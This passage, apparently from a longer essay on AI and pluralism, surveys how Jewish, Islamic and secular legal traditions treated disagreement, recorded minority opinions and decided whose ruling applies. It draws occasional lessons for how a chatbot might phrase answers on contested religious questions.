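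Hidary agrees, and adds that the rabbis often had a safer option. The schools of Hillel and Shammai, two early groups of rabbis, disagreed about how to recite the Shema, a declaration of faith that Jews say every morning and evening. Shammai's school required people to recite it standing in the morning and lying down at night, while Hillel's allowed any posture. Anyone who followed Shammai's rule would satisfy both schools, so a rabbi who thought only one was right, but did not know which, could have told everyone to follow that rule.

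In other cases of doubt, the rabbis took the safe course. For example, the Babylonian rabbi Rava ruled that a traveller who had lost track of which day was the Sabbath, when work is forbidden, should do only as much work each day as he needed to stay alive. For the Shema, by contrast, the passage lets people follow either school, which suggests to Hidary that the rabbis saw truth in both.

Hayes argues in *Theoretical Pluralism in the Talmud* that permission to follow either of two rulings does not show that both are right, because a ruling can be binding without being right. She calls a ruling valid if a recognised authority issued it by the accepted procedure, and authentic if its content is right, which for the rabbis meant that it matched God's will. The rabbis sometimes enforced rulings that they did not believe to be authentic. In a famous story about an oven, God endorses one side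 of an argument and the rabbis follow the majority, who are on the other.

Hayes also points out that three of the five passages explain, without mentioning truth, that both views are allowed because the usual procedure had failed to settle the law. She does not think the strict option was always safe either, because students who saw their teachers follow it might mistake it for settled law.

Hidary read Hayes as saying that the rabbis always believed in one right answer, but Hayes says this is not her view. She accepts that some general statements in the Talmud treat rival opinions as true, such as the saying that "these and these are the words of the living God". She also finds cases where the rabbis identify one formally correct answer, which they sometimes set aside for a kinder or more practical one. She considers the five passages inconclusive.

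Hidary concedes that these passages do not explicitly address whether there are several truths. His reading remains possible, but Hayes is right that the passages do not prove it. Her argument also applies beyond the Talmud, since people can permit two practices without settling whether both are right.

Muslim jurists debated which disagreements are legitimate by asking whether every mujtahid, or qualified jurist, is correct. *The Classical Juristic Debate on Whether Every Mujtahid was Correct* (2023) explains that they were asking whether a right answer exists when the revealed sources are unclear. The infallibilists said that it does not. They considered any qualified jurist correct if the evidence supported his conclusion, even if another jurist correctly reached the opposite one. Most jurists were fallibilists, who held that only one answer is correct and that God knows it, but that humans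 cannot be certain which it is. They therefore respected any position that a qualified scholar had reached by doing his utmost to find the truth.

A well-known saying of the Prophet supports this tolerance of honest error. Under it, a judge who strives and gets the answer right receives two rewards, and one who strives and gets it wrong receives one. Anchassi and Gleave (2024), in *‘Is Every Mujtahid Correct?’ and the Implications of Holding Incorrect Theological Beliefs*, note that both camps accepted some diversity of legal opinion. For a fallibilist, at most one of the schools' rulings on congregational prayer can be right, but all of them can be legitimate.

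### How to treat a rival view

People who agree about truth can still disagree about how to treat those who act on a rival view. *Dispute for the Sake of Heaven* (Hidary, 2010) sorts the rabbis' attitudes into four types. For each type, the table adds an invented reply that a model with that attitude might give to a Hanbali man who asks about his Maliki neighbour, who prays at home.

| Attitude | Example from rabbinic literature | What the model would say |
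|---|---|---|
| **Universal monism:** only one practice is valid, and its followers should oppose the others | The law of the rebellious elder, which sets the death penalty for a scholar who defies the high court's ruling (there are no reports of anyone carrying it out) | "He is neglecting a duty, and you should tell him so." |
| **Particular monism:** only one practice is valid, but its followers leave others alone | Visiting rabbis meet strict local customs that they consider baseless, and do not protest | "He is neglecting a duty, but you needn't raise it with him." |
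| **Particular pluralism:** the other practice is valid for those who follow it, but not for one's own group | One rabbi's town eats poultry with milk, which other rabbis forbid | "It is fine for him as a Maliki, but it wouldn't be for you." |
| **Universal pluralism:** the other practice is an equally good option, or at least one accepts the results of the other group's decisions | The followers of Hillel and Shammai marry each other despite disagreeing about marriage law | "It is fine for him, and you could do the same." |

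These attitudes do not follow from beliefs about truth. A monist may think that several opinions are true but still want everyone to follow one practice so that the community does not split. A pluralist may think that only one opinion is true but that nobody can tell which. Hidary found that hardly any rabbinic texts, even those that demand a single practice, explicitly deny that several opinions can be valid in theory.

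A public chatbot that adopted either kind of monism would have to choose a school and tell followers of the others that they are wrong. Universal pluralism would commit it to the view that ordinary believers may move between schools, which Muslim jurists dispute. Particular pluralism is closest to how the Sunni schools usually treat each other, but "it is fine for him" can sound like a verdict on who is right. "His school allows it" gives the man the same practical information without implying a verdict.

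### Claims that take no side on truth

"His school allows it" is a claim about what a school teaches, and anyone can check it in Maliki books. A model can make several other claims without deciding which ruling is true:

- who recognises a view ("Sunni Muslims accept both schools");
- what reasons its supporters give ("Hanbalis cite the report about burning houses");
- what follows if a person accepts it ("if you follow the Hanbali school, you should go").

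Sometimes a model can also point to an action that every side accepts. Quadri, in *Intellectual and Practical Caution as Grounds for Legal Pluralism* (2021), traces a maxim among Shafi'i jurists that it is better to avoid a disagreement where possible. Shafi'is let travellers shorten some prayers on a two-day journey, while Hanafis require three days. The thirteenth-century Shafi'i jurist Ibn ʿAbd al-Salām therefore advised people on a two-day journey to pray in full, which satisfies both schools. He reasoned that the other side might be right. Al-Zarkashī, a later Shafi'i, held that the maxim applies whether or not every qualified jurist (mujtahid) is correct.

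A man who goes to the mosque satisfies the ruling of every school of Islamic law on congregational prayer. A model can tell him this, but it should add that his own school may not require him to go. Otherwise it would be presenting cautious advice as a stricter ruling than the one he follows.

Some statements that sound neutral take a side. "Both schools are right" and "there is no right answer" are infallibilist claims, which most classical jurists rejected. "One of them must be wrong" is a fallibilist claim. "Both are valid" is ambiguous. It may mean only that recognised authorities issued both rulings, which is how Hayes uses "valid", or that both rulings are true. A model that uses the phrase should specify which sense applies.

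A model cannot be neutral about everything, since its developers have to decide which views to include. A universal monist, who believes that only one view is correct, would object to presenting a rival view as legitimate. A model also shouldn't stay neutral when the evidence settles a question. If someone asks how humans came to exist, the model should say that they evolved, not just list who believes what.

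## How do courts and religious traditions preserve minority opinions?

Judges and religious scholars had to decide what to do with rejected opinions long before anyone trained an AI model on people's preferences. A community that needs one rule to act on can drop the losing view, keep it but label it as rejected, or hide the disagreement. Jewish, Muslim and secular jurists have collectively tried all three, and many explained their reasons.

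### Three reasons to record a rejected view

The Mishnah is a collection of Jewish law that rabbis in Roman Palestine completed in the early third century. It serves as a law code, yet almost every chapter includes rejected opinions. *Untranslating Maḥloqet* (2025), an article on the rabbinic concept of dispute, compares this to a traffic law in which the stop signal is red according to one senator, green according to the majority party and orange according to another senator.

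Three paragraphs in the tractate Eduyot explain the practice. Paragraph 1:4 concerns Hillel and Shammai, who gave their names to the two schools. OU Torah's *Eduyos 1:4-5* explains that both men had withdrawn their opinions after two humble weavers testified, so the law followed neither. The rabbis recorded the opinions anyway, to teach later generations "that they should not be insistent in their opinions" (Hayes's translation for Posen Library's *Mishnah Eduyyot*). To learn from how these two great scholars gave way, a reader needs to know what they first thought.

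According to paragraph 1:5, when one scholar disagrees with many, the law follows the many, but the rabbis keep the individual's opinion so that a later court can rely on it if the court finds it acceptable.

In 1:6 Rabbi Judah gives nearly the opposite reason. Someone may, in good faith, cite a ruling learned from a teacher. If the record names the scholar who held that ruling and shows that his view was rejected, others can explain where the ruling came from and why nobody follows it.

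So 1:5 treats recorded minority opinions as options for later courts, while 1:6 treats them as closed cases. The Mishnah presents the first view anonymously, as the majority's, and attributes the second to Judah. The Tosefta, a companion collection, reverses the attributions, so Judah is the one who wants later courts to be able to use minority opinions. A commentary on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, points out the irony that in the Mishnah's version, Judah's opinion about minority opinions is itself a minority opinion. Later courts could therefore adopt it under the majority's reasoning but not under his own.

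A court that wants to revive a minority opinion and a scholar who wants it to stay rejected both need a record showing who held it and that it lost.

### What a later court may do with it

Paragraph 1:5 continues with a rule that no court may set aside another court's decision unless it is greater "in wisdom and in number". The rule's connection to recording minority opinions is unclear, and commentators interpret it differently.

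According to a Sefaria commentary on the paragraph, a later court must be both wiser and larger than the earlier court to change the law, unless it is adopting a recorded minority opinion. For example, Akavia ben Mahalalel permitted people to use certain wool from a blemished firstborn animal, and the sages forbade it. On this reading, a later court could permit the wool by relying on Akavia's recorded opinion.

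Bartenura, a fifteenth-century Italian rabbi whose commentary appears in *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 1 Mishnah 5*, thinks the rule protects an individual's opinion that a court has already revived. Once a court has ruled by that opinion, a later court cannot overturn the ruling unless its head is wiser and it has more students.

The twelfth-century jurist and philosopher Maimonides confines the rule to decrees and customs. In Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Rebels 2*, he holds that a high court may overrule an earlier high court's interpretation of scripture, because people must follow the court of their own time. Only a decree that has spread among the whole people needs a greater court to repeal it. (Every high court had 71 members, so he takes "number" to mean the sages of the generation who accept the ruling.) If he is right, a court does not need a recorded dissent to permit it to reinterpret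 scripture, though the dissent can still supply an argument. Samson of Sens, a rabbi of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries quoted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Majority Rule*, describes that kind of change, in which most scholars of a later generation agree with the lone dissenter and the law then follows them.

In Jewish law, a scholar outvoted by the high court could go on teaching his opinion exactly as before. Ben-Menahem, Edrei and Hecht show in *Windows onto Jewish Legal Culture* that the law of the rebellious elder, which threatened death for defying the court, applied only if he ruled that people should act on that opinion.

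### Both schools' words, one school's law

The best-known statement of this arrangement is on page 13b of Eruvin, a tractate of the Babylonian Talmud. For three years the schools of Hillel and Shammai each insisted that the law followed their view. Then a heavenly voice announced, as Posen Library's *Hillel and Shammai* translates it, that "Both these and those are words of the living God". It added that in practice people must follow Hillel's school.

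The passage separates an opinion's worth from whether it is binding, whatever its first half implies about truth. According to the passage, the teaching of Shammai's school is holy, but his followers may not rule by it. Ritva, a medieval Spanish commentator whose explanation is in Sefaria's *Paradoxes of Oral Torah*, passes on a tradition that God showed Moses 49 reasons to forbid each thing and 49 to permit it, and left the decision to the sages of each generation.

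The Talmud then asks why Hillel's school won if both were right. The answer, given in full in Sefaria's *Eiruvin 13b*, is that the school's members were agreeable and patient, taught Shammai's opinions along with their own, and put Shammai's first. The answer doesn't mention their legal arguments. *These and Those Are the Words of the Living God, but …*, a study of the saying's history, finds that the Jerusalem Talmud, by contrast, used the saying only for the ruling in Hillel's favour and played down the praise for Shammai's school.

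### A code without disputes

Maimonides wanted to end the practice of recording contrary opinions alongside the law. His code, the *Mishneh Torah*, leaves them out, along with sources and the names of the sages behind each law. The legal historian Menachem Elon, in My Jewish Learning's *Goals of the Mishneh Torah*, quotes Maimonides' practical reason. In a time of calamities, few people could understand the older books, and Maimonides thought young and old alike should be able to find the law without "one person saying one thing and another something else".

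Maimonides also had a philosophical reason. According to *Untranslating Maḥloqet*, he believed that human beings need each other to survive but differ too much to live together unless a law makes them behave alike. He thought disputes bring those differences back into the law and defeat its purpose. He therefore sided with Rabbi Judah's account of the Mishnah, and thought its editor had named the losing opinions to put an end to them.

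Maimonides' fiercest critic was Abraham ben David of Provence, known as Rabad. In My Jewish Learning's *Critical Reactions to Mishneh Torah*, Elon quotes Rabad's complaint that a judge often changes his mind on learning that a greater authority disagreed with him. A judge who reads an unattributed ruling cannot tell whether its author outranks him, or whether earlier authorities disagreed and Maimonides chose between them. A century later, another critic, Asheri, reviewed a case in which a judge had relied on the code, misunderstood it, and ruled wrongly because he had not checked the Talmud.

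Someone who gets a single confident ruling from a chatbot is in much the same position as Rabad's judge. But Maimonides was right that people need an answer they can use, and his format eventually prevailed. About four centuries later, Joseph Caro also stated rules categorically in the *Shulhan Arukh*, which became the most authoritative code of Jewish law. He generally settled disputes by following any two of three leading predecessors who agreed. Caro had already set out the sources and conflicting opinions in a much longer work, the *Beit Yosef*, and a judge with doubts could check them there, which answers a good part of Rabad's objection.

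### Verdicts in the court's name

The rabbis who preserved disputes about what the law is were much less willing to reveal how judges had voted in a particular case. The Mishnah forbids a judge to leave the court and tell the losing party that he was on their side but his colleagues outvoted him. The passage, which Nevins (2008) translates in *Sanhendrin 3:7*, treats this as a form of talebearing.

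The Talmud, in Sanhedrin 30a, records three opinions on how to write up a split verdict. OU Torah's *Sanhedrin* explains the reasoning behind them:

- Rabbi Yohanan would write only "not liable", to avoid gossip.
- Resh Lakish would record each judge's opinion, because a bare verdict looks like a lie. It suggests that the judges were unanimous.
- Rabbi Elazar would write that "from their words" the defendant was found not liable, which hints at a discussion without exposing anyone.

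The law follows Rabbi Elazar, so the judgment is issued in the name of the court, and the judge who disagreed must sign it too. In Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sanhedrin 3:10*, Resh Lakish also worries that a later scholar who reasons as the dissenter did will wrongly believe that the dissenter had joined in the mistake. The editor's note adds that a dissent might one day become the majority opinion, and its author should then get the credit. That is close to the argument of Eduyot 1:5, but the law did not adopt it here. A litigant who knows which judge ruled against him can hold a grudge.

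### The signed dissent

Common-law courts, which treat past decisions as binding, mostly take Resh Lakish's side. A US Supreme Court justice who loses a vote may publish a signed opinion with full reasons, but it binds nobody. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg said of dissenters, "you're writing for a future age" (quoted in New Jersey State Bar Foundation, 2025).

The standard example is John Marshall Harlan's lone dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), in which the Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. Harlan argued that such a law really meant that Black citizens were too inferior to sit with white ones, and that the Constitution is "color-blind". In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Court unanimously ruled that racially segregated state schools were unconstitutional.

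Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion in *Brown* does not cite Harlan's dissent. Warren relied on the importance of education and the harm that segregation does to children, as the extracts in Street Law's *How a Dissent Can Presage a Ruling* (2020) show. He treated *Plessy* as a case about transport and limited his conclusion to public education. Street Law calls his premises "slightly different" from Harlan's, which understates the gap. Harlan's argument applies as much to trains as to schools, whereas Warren's might have applied only to schools. Over the next two years, the Court extended the result to beaches, golf courses and buses in brief orders that gave almost no reasons.

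The Supreme Court therefore adopted Harlan's conclusion after 58 years, but it less clearly adopted his reasoning. Judges still argue about which principle *Brown* stands for. *Taking the Name Brown in Vain* (2025) accuses justices on both sides of a 2023 university admissions case of citing general language from *Brown* as if it had set broad rules on the use of race.

### How often dissents win

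Good figures on the share of dissents that later become law are hard to find, and the nearest substitute is a count of overruled decisions. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* finds that 236 of the Court's 29,202 rulings up to the 2024 term overturned an earlier one. Some overturned several, so the Court has overturned about 290 decisions, or 1% of its rulings. Those decisions had stood for an average of 29 years, and ten had lasted a century or more.

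This is a rough guide at best. Many rulings had no dissent to adopt. In the 1920s, under Chief Justice William Howard Taft, 84% of the Court's opinions were unanimous. A court can also overturn a decision for reasons that no dissenter gave, or borrow from a dissent without overturning anything.

Citations also suggest that most dissents have little later influence. Krishnakumar (2000), in *On the Evolution of the Canonical Dissent*, looked for dissents that later Supreme Court opinions had cited favourably at least ten times. She found a small group of famous ones, but few others had been cited more than three or four times. Style seems to matter as well as substance. *How to Lose Cases and Influence People* reports that later majorities more often cite dissents with distinctive words and negative emotion.

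Citation counts miss some dissents that later prevailed, though. In 1870 the Court struck down the law that had made paper money legal tender, over a dissent by Justice Samuel Miller. About a year later it reversed itself, echoing Miller's argument without mentioning him. Krishnakumar attributes this to embarrassment, since the Court of that period feared that admitting mistakes would damage its authority. A civil war and a constitutional amendment vindicated the dissenters in *Dred Scott* (1857), the decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans, so later judges had little need to cite them. In her account, dissents first became famous in the 1930s and after, once the public had already turned against the decisions they criticised. It is therefore hard to tell how much a dissent causes a change in the law and how much it lends legitimacy to a change that was coming anyway.

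A recorded dissent does not lower the bar for overruling a Supreme Court decision, although it does in Jewish law, according to the Sefaria commentary. The Court can overturn even a unanimous decision. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never given a complete list of the factors it considers, which makes its reversals difficult to predict.

### The case for withholding dissents

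The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on EU law, publishes no dissents. Its statute requires the judges to keep their deliberations secret. They issue one judgment, and those who disagreed also sign it, much as under the rabbinic rule.

The strongest argument for this secrecy is that it protects the judges' independence. Each member state nominates a judge for a six-year term that the governments can renew. If votes were public, a government could punish a judge who had ruled against it, and a judge who hoped to stay might vote with that in mind. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, does publish dissents, but its judges serve a single nine-year term. Supporters of secrecy also argue that rulings that must be accepted across 27 national legal systems are easier to obey when the court publishes no dissents, because a losing government cannot then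 quote dissenting judges as proof that it was right.

SCOTUSblog describes a proposal by the legal scholar Suzanna Sherry to abolish both dissents and signed opinions at the US Supreme Court, so that fewer justices become celebrities.

When a court issues a single judgment, its judges may have to bargain over the wording until everyone can sign, and readers cannot see which points were contested. The EU court partly addresses this through advocates general, who publish signed, reasoned and non-binding opinions in many cases before the judges decide. If the judges reject an advocate general's argument, it remains on the public record, but readers still cannot tell whether one judge found it convincing or nearly half of them did.

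The argument for secrecy is that it protects officeholders who face pressure. This argument is much weaker for positions their holders have already published, such as the rulings of the schools of law.

### Books of disagreement

Muslim jurists made disagreement a subject of study, which they called *ikhtilaf*. Al-Shafi'i, the founder of the Shafi'i school, divided legal knowledge into consensus and disagreement. Laabdi's *ᶜIlm al-ikhtilāf in Modern Western and Muslim Studies of Juristic Disagreement* shows that jurists were writing books on disagreement before al-Shafi'i did. Abu Yusuf, a Hanafi judge who died in 798, wrote one on the differences between Abu Hanifa and another Iraqi jurist, Ibn Abi Layla, and al-Shafi'i later added comments to it. Al-Tahawi, who died in 933, covered the differences among jurists more broadly.

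The fuller catalogues also explain why jurists disagreed. Ibn Rushd, the twelfth-century judge and philosopher known in Europe as Averroes, usually states what jurists agree on, then who holds each disputed position, and then the cause of the dispute. He writes that most jurists consider congregational prayer a sunna or a communal obligation, while the Zahiris, a school that later died out, consider it a duty of each person. He traces the dispute to conflicting reports of what the Prophet said. Readers can then see what would have to change for someone to move from one position to the other.

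Most Sunni jurists treated a consensus as binding, so these records of disagreement among qualified scholars kept a legal question open. Jurists argued over whether a later consensus could close it. Shafi'i jurists attribute to their founder the saying that opinions do not die with the people who held them.

Some minority opinions were adopted long after they were first rejected. The four Sunni schools generally held that a husband who pronounces three divorces at once ends the marriage irrevocably. Ibn Taymiyya, a Hanbali jurist who died in 1328, counted the three as one, and the authorities jailed him over his rulings on divorce. Egypt adopted the single count by law in 1929.

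### What the records have in common

These systems preserve a minority opinion along with some or all of the following: the name of whoever held it, the reasons for it, a label showing its status, and a rule about when it can be revived.

| | Mishnah | US Supreme Court dissent | Islamic catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named holder** | The individual scholar or school | The judge who signs it | The jurist or school |
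| **Reasons** | Often missing, though the Talmud tries to supply them | Argued in full | In the fuller works, the texts each side relies on |
| **Marked status** | Set against "the sages" or an unnamed majority | Labelled as a dissent | Listed as disputed rather than agreed |
| **Rule for revival** | A later court may rely on it, though Rabbi Judah disagrees | A later majority may overrule the decision | Jurists may still adopt it unless a consensus has closed the question |

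In the Mishnah, an opinion given without a name can be the one that became law. *Conflict of Opinion* cites a Talmudic rule that if a dispute appears in one place and one of its opinions appears later in the same division without a name, the law follows the unnamed opinion.

Each of the four features prevents a different mistake. Without the name, nobody can judge how much authority an opinion has, which was Rabad's complaint. Without the reasons, a later court can copy the opinion but cannot test it or apply it to a new case. Without the status, a reader may take a rejected opinion for the law. Without a rule for revival, the opinion is only a historical record. Preference data for language models usually has none of the four, and even a dataset that keeps every rater's vote leaves out the opinion behind it.

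### Who gets left out

All these systems record the opinions of people they already recognise. Akavia, who permitted the wool, refused to retract four opinions even when the sages offered to make him head of the court if he did. According to one account in Eduyot, they banned him for it and stoned his coffin. Rabbi Judah does not believe they would have done this to so wise a man, and says they banned Eliezer ben Hanokh, who had questioned the rules on the purity of hands. The passage sets out each of Akavia's four opinions but gives only Eliezer's offence and punishment, so no later court could rely on Eliezer's reasoning.

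Whole groups can disappear in the same way. Maimonides distinguished the rebellious elder, who disputed a ruling from inside the system, from the Sadducees, a Jewish movement that rejected the rabbis' oral law. The Mishnah quotes the Sadducees a few times, but does so to answer them, and none of their own books survive.

A record of disagreement can also omit a view that only later gains recognition. Al-Tabari, a historian and jurist who died in Baghdad in 923, left Ahmad ibn Hanbal out of his book on the disagreements of the jurists. The chronicler Ibn al-Athir reports that al-Tabari, when asked why, said Ibn Hanbal had been a scholar of hadith and not a jurist. Ibn Hanbal's followers, who became the Hanbali school, were furious. A model that learned the range of Islamic legal opinion only from al-Tabari's book would leave out Ibn Hanbal's views.

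## How do legal and religious traditions decide whose ruling applies?

Even with a record of every opinion, people still need to know which one to act on. A couple's families may follow different rabbis, or a trader and a customer may follow different schools of law. Communities have mostly handled this by dividing cases among authorities, which lets them leave open who is right. They have disagreed about which cases each authority should decide and how freely people may switch between authorities.

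### Two courts in one city

The verse "You shall not cut yourselves" (Deuteronomy 14:1) bans gashing the skin in mourning, but the rabbis also read it as a ban on splitting into factions. In Hadran's *Yevamot 14*, a translation of a page of the Babylonian Talmud, two fourth-century rabbis disagree about how far this ban goes. Abaye forbids two courts in one city to follow different schools, one ruling by Shammai and the other by Hillel, but allows this for courts in different cities. Rava objects that the two schools lived side by side, so Abaye's rule would condemn them. Rava forbids only a split within one court, where half the judges rule one way and half the other.

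Maimonides thought the ban was meant to prevent quarrels, and on his reading Abaye's rule protects the peace of the town. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Prohibition of Lo Titgodedu (II)* contrasts this with the view of Rashi, an eleventh-century French commentator, who thought the ban prevents the impression that there is more than one Torah. On Rashi's view, distance matters less than whether each practice belongs to a distinct community. Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi, had to explain why villagers could hear the book of Esther in a market town days before the townspeople read it there. One of his answers was that the villagers had their own designated place for the reading.

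Rava's rule protects the person who comes to court. Someone in a town with two courts can find out which one to obey, but if one court gives two rulings, they can't tell which to follow. The rule is so narrow that Hidary finds it hard to think of a case that would break it. He adds that Abaye and Rava may just have been describing where they lived. Abaye's town, Pumbedita, was small and probably had one court, while Rava's, Mahoza, was a suburb of the Persian capital and must have had several.

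### Marrying across the divide

The schools of Hillel and Shammai disagreed about who could marry whom. Under biblical law, a man whose brother died childless was expected to marry the widow. Suppose the dead man had two wives, and one was the surviving brother's daughter, whom he could not marry. Shammai's school let him marry the other wife, but Hillel's school forbade it and counted any child of that marriage as a mamzer, whom most Jews may not marry.

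Even so, according to Posen Library's *Mishnah Yevamot*, members of the two schools married into each other's families. They also prepared ritually pure food with each other's utensils, although they disagreed about which utensils were pure.

The Talmud gives two possible explanations for how the schools of Shammai and Hillel got along despite their conflicting rulings. Shammai's school may never have acted on its own rulings, so there was nothing to tolerate. Or it did act on them, but told Hillel's followers which people and utensils were affected so that they could avoid them. The Talmud calls the second explanation reasonable, because without such warnings Hillel's followers could not have shared the utensils safely. If it is right, neither school had to accept the other's rulings, as long as each was honest about where it had applied its own.

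### A rabbi for each town

Rabbis in Babylonia often treated disagreements as a matter of territory. When a colleague pointed out that Mahoza allowed meat that other towns forbade, one rabbi replied, "Each river follows its own course." According to a passage that Hidary discusses, the city of Babylon and its surroundings followed Rav, and Nehardea and its surroundings followed Shmuel, both leading rabbis of the third century. Nehardea's territory extended as far as its local measure, the qab, was used.

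A judge called Rav Nahman once heard the case of a woman from Mahoza who had married a man from Nehardea. One authority, Rav, held that a dead man's heirs could stop supporting his widow once they paid her marriage settlement, while another, Shmuel, held that they could not. Rav Nahman recognised the woman's Mahoza accent and said Rav's ruling applied. When he learned that her husband was from Nehardea, he switched to Shmuel's, so her marriage rather than her birthplace determined whose ruling applied.

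Visiting rabbis were expected to respect the local rabbi's authority. When the wall between two courtyards collapsed on the Sabbath, Shmuel had a cloak carried out to fill the gap. Rav thought carrying there was forbidden, but he only turned his face away. The Talmud explains that he didn't object because this was Shmuel's town. Students had less leeway, and a local rabbi banned one for following a lenient ruling in a town that kept Rav's stricter one, even though the lenient ruling was more widely accepted.

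The result was much tolerance between towns but little within them. Hidary contrasts this with the Jerusalem Talmud, which lets towns differ over customs but not over law. He suggests geography partly explains the difference. Babylonian rabbis lived far apart and led their own communities, while many rabbis in Palestine lived near Tiberias or Sepphoris and competed for the same followers. He concedes he cannot prove this, because the Talmud itself is the main evidence for how Babylonian rabbis behaved.

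### Four chief judges in Cairo

Territory is a poor guide to whose ruling applies when followers of several schools of Islamic law live in the same city. Cairo already had a Shafi'i chief judge when Sultan Baybars reformed the courts in 1265, and Baybars added a Hanafi, a Maliki and a Hanbali. Damascus followed a year later, and other cities in Egypt and Syria did so over the next century.

Rapoport (2012), in *Royal Justice and Religious Law*, argues that the reform made the law both predictable and flexible. It was predictable because each judge had to follow the established doctrine of his own school. A Shafi'i jurist of the time, al-Fazari, explained that this kept judges above suspicion, since a judge who could borrow from any school might choose a ruling to suit a friend. He said the restriction was required by good administration rather than by divine law. The law was flexible because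 litigants, whatever their own school, could go to whichever of the four judges followed the doctrine that suited their case.

The decree that appointed a Hanbali chief judge in Damascus in 1332 lists business for which residents often needed a Hanbali, which shows why people wanted a choice of judge. Only the Hanbali school allowed sharecropping contracts in which the farmer supplied the seed, and only it enforced a promise in a marriage contract not to move the bride from her home town. Hanbali and Maliki judges could also dissolve the marriage of a woman whose husband had deserted her without support.

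People also chose between rulings outside the law courts. The sultans and their officers were mostly Hanafis, but Mauder reports in *Legal Diversity at the Late Mamlūk Court* that they often followed the Shafi'i school at dinner because it let them eat horse meat. Sultan al-Ghawri asked whether he could pray in a tunic whose sleeves covered his hands. His Hanafi chief judge replied that Hanafis disapproved and Shafi'is did not, and advised him to wear it.

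But sometimes officials chose the judge, and the accused had no say. Most jurists in the other schools spared heretics who repented, whereas Maliki judges sentenced them to death anyway. Officials therefore sent heresy cases to Maliki judges.

The choice also depended on the ruler's consent. In 1352–53, Persian merchants complained to the sultan that traders in Cairo had taken their goods without paying, and that a Hanafi judge had then declared some of the traders bankrupt. The sultan had an army officer take the debtors out of prison and punish them until they paid, and he barred the judge from hearing such cases. Military courts later took over much of the judges' work on debt and marriage.

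### Picking the easiest ruling and combining two

If every school is legitimate, believers may seem free to choose the easiest ruling on each question. Jurists called this practice *tatabbu' al-rukhas*, or seeking out dispensations. They had a separate term, *talfiq*, for combining the opinions of two schools in a single act or transaction.

Combining rulings from two schools of law can produce a result that neither accepts. Muslims wash before prayer and must wash again after certain events. Hanafis count a flowing wound as one of these events, but not touching one's wife. Shafi'is hold the reverse. Suppose a man bleeds, touches his wife and then prays without washing again. He can cite the Shafi'is about the blood and the Hanafis about the touch, but both schools would consider his prayer invalid.

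Early jurists almost unanimously opposed choosing legal opinions for their usefulness, according to Syracuse University Press's summary of *Pragmatism in Islamic Law*, by the legal historian Ahmed Fekry Ibrahim. They thought a jurist should look for the opinion most likely to express God's will, and an opinion's convenience is not evidence that it does. Acceptance of the practice grew from the thirteenth century, when Baybars appointed the four judges.

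Ibrahim then examined more than a thousand cases from three Egyptian courts of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. People from many levels of society, including the poor, used the differences between schools to avoid stricter rules. *Pragmatism in Islamic law*, the Middle East Librarians Association's review of the book, mentions cases about sales, contracts, property and marriage. The court records are strong evidence that choosing between schools in this way is older than the modern reformers whom historians had often credited with inventing it.

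Some scholars objected to arrangements that courts would approve. The nineteenth-century Egyptian jurist al-Bajuri complained about couples who used two schools to get round a triple divorce, and called those who did this "the lowlife who persistently skip the prayers and commit sins". After three divorces, a woman could return to her husband only if she had married someone else and that marriage had ended. Islamic Law Blog's *Hāshiyat al-Bajūrī* (2018) describes a scheme in which she married a young boy before a Shafi'i judge, who recognised such marriages. The boy's guardian then ended the marriage under Maliki or Hanbali law, even if a judge of that school would have considered other parts of the contract invalid.

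A deserted wife who went to a Hanbali judge was also choosing a school for its result. The difference is that one school allowed everything she did, and a judge of that school examined the whole case. This suggests that people may reasonably choose an authority if they accept its conditions along with its permissions. That limit would stop al-Bajuri's couples, but it would not stop someone from choosing a new authority for each new problem.

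### Connecting factors in modern courts

Modern courts face the same problem when a case involves more than one country or state. They use choice-of-law rules, which select the applicable law based on a connecting factor. For accidents, US courts traditionally applied the law of the place where the accident happened.

*Babcock v. Jackson* (1963) showed how arbitrary it could be to apply the law of the place where an injury happened. Georgia Babcock, from Rochester, New York, was hurt when her friend William Jackson crashed his car on a weekend trip to Ontario. Ontario barred passengers who had not paid for the ride from suing the driver, while New York let them sue. New York's highest court applied New York law because both people lived there, the car was kept and insured there, and the trip began and was due to end there, whereas only the crash happened in Ontario.

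The court added that Ontario's law would normally govern how carefully Jackson had to drive. A judge can therefore take the standard of driving from one place and the right to sue from another. Lawyers call this *dépeçage*, and it has the same weakness as *talfiq*, since combining the laws may produce a result that neither place would have reached alone. The argument for it is that each law governs the question it has most to do with, and that a judge rather than an interested party makes the division.

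### Dividing a subject between governments

In a federation, the constitution divides authority by subject, so two governments can rule the same person in the same place. Canada divides authority even over marriage, with Parliament deciding who may marry and the provinces controlling the ceremony.

In 2003 the federal government asked the Supreme Court of Canada about a draft bill to allow same-sex marriage. The Court answered in 2004 that Parliament could open marriage to same-sex couples. The bill also declared that religious officials could refuse to perform such weddings, but the Court held that Parliament had no power to enact this, because the provinces regulate the ceremony. The Court said that clergy were already protected by the constitution's guarantee of religious freedom, which binds both levels of government and prevents the state from forcing them to marry same-sex couples against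 their beliefs.

Dividing authority by subject lets each side decide some questions without winning the whole argument, but someone has to decide where one subject ends and the next begins. The Supreme Court of Canada did this in *Reference re Same-Sex Marriage*.

### Local discretion under a shared minimum

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. On some questions it allows each state a "margin of appreciation", a range within which national authorities may decide for themselves.

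The leading case is *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a translation of a Danish guide for schoolchildren that included a chapter on sex. An English court convicted him under the obscenity laws and ordered the destruction of the copies police had seized. He argued that this violated his freedom of expression and pointed out that the book had appeared in many other European countries.

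The Court rejected his complaint by thirteen votes to one. It found no shared European view of morals, and reasoned that national authorities knew their own societies better than international judges could. England could therefore suppress a book that Denmark allowed. But the Court also held that freedom of expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", and that it would review whether a state had stayed within its margin of appreciation.

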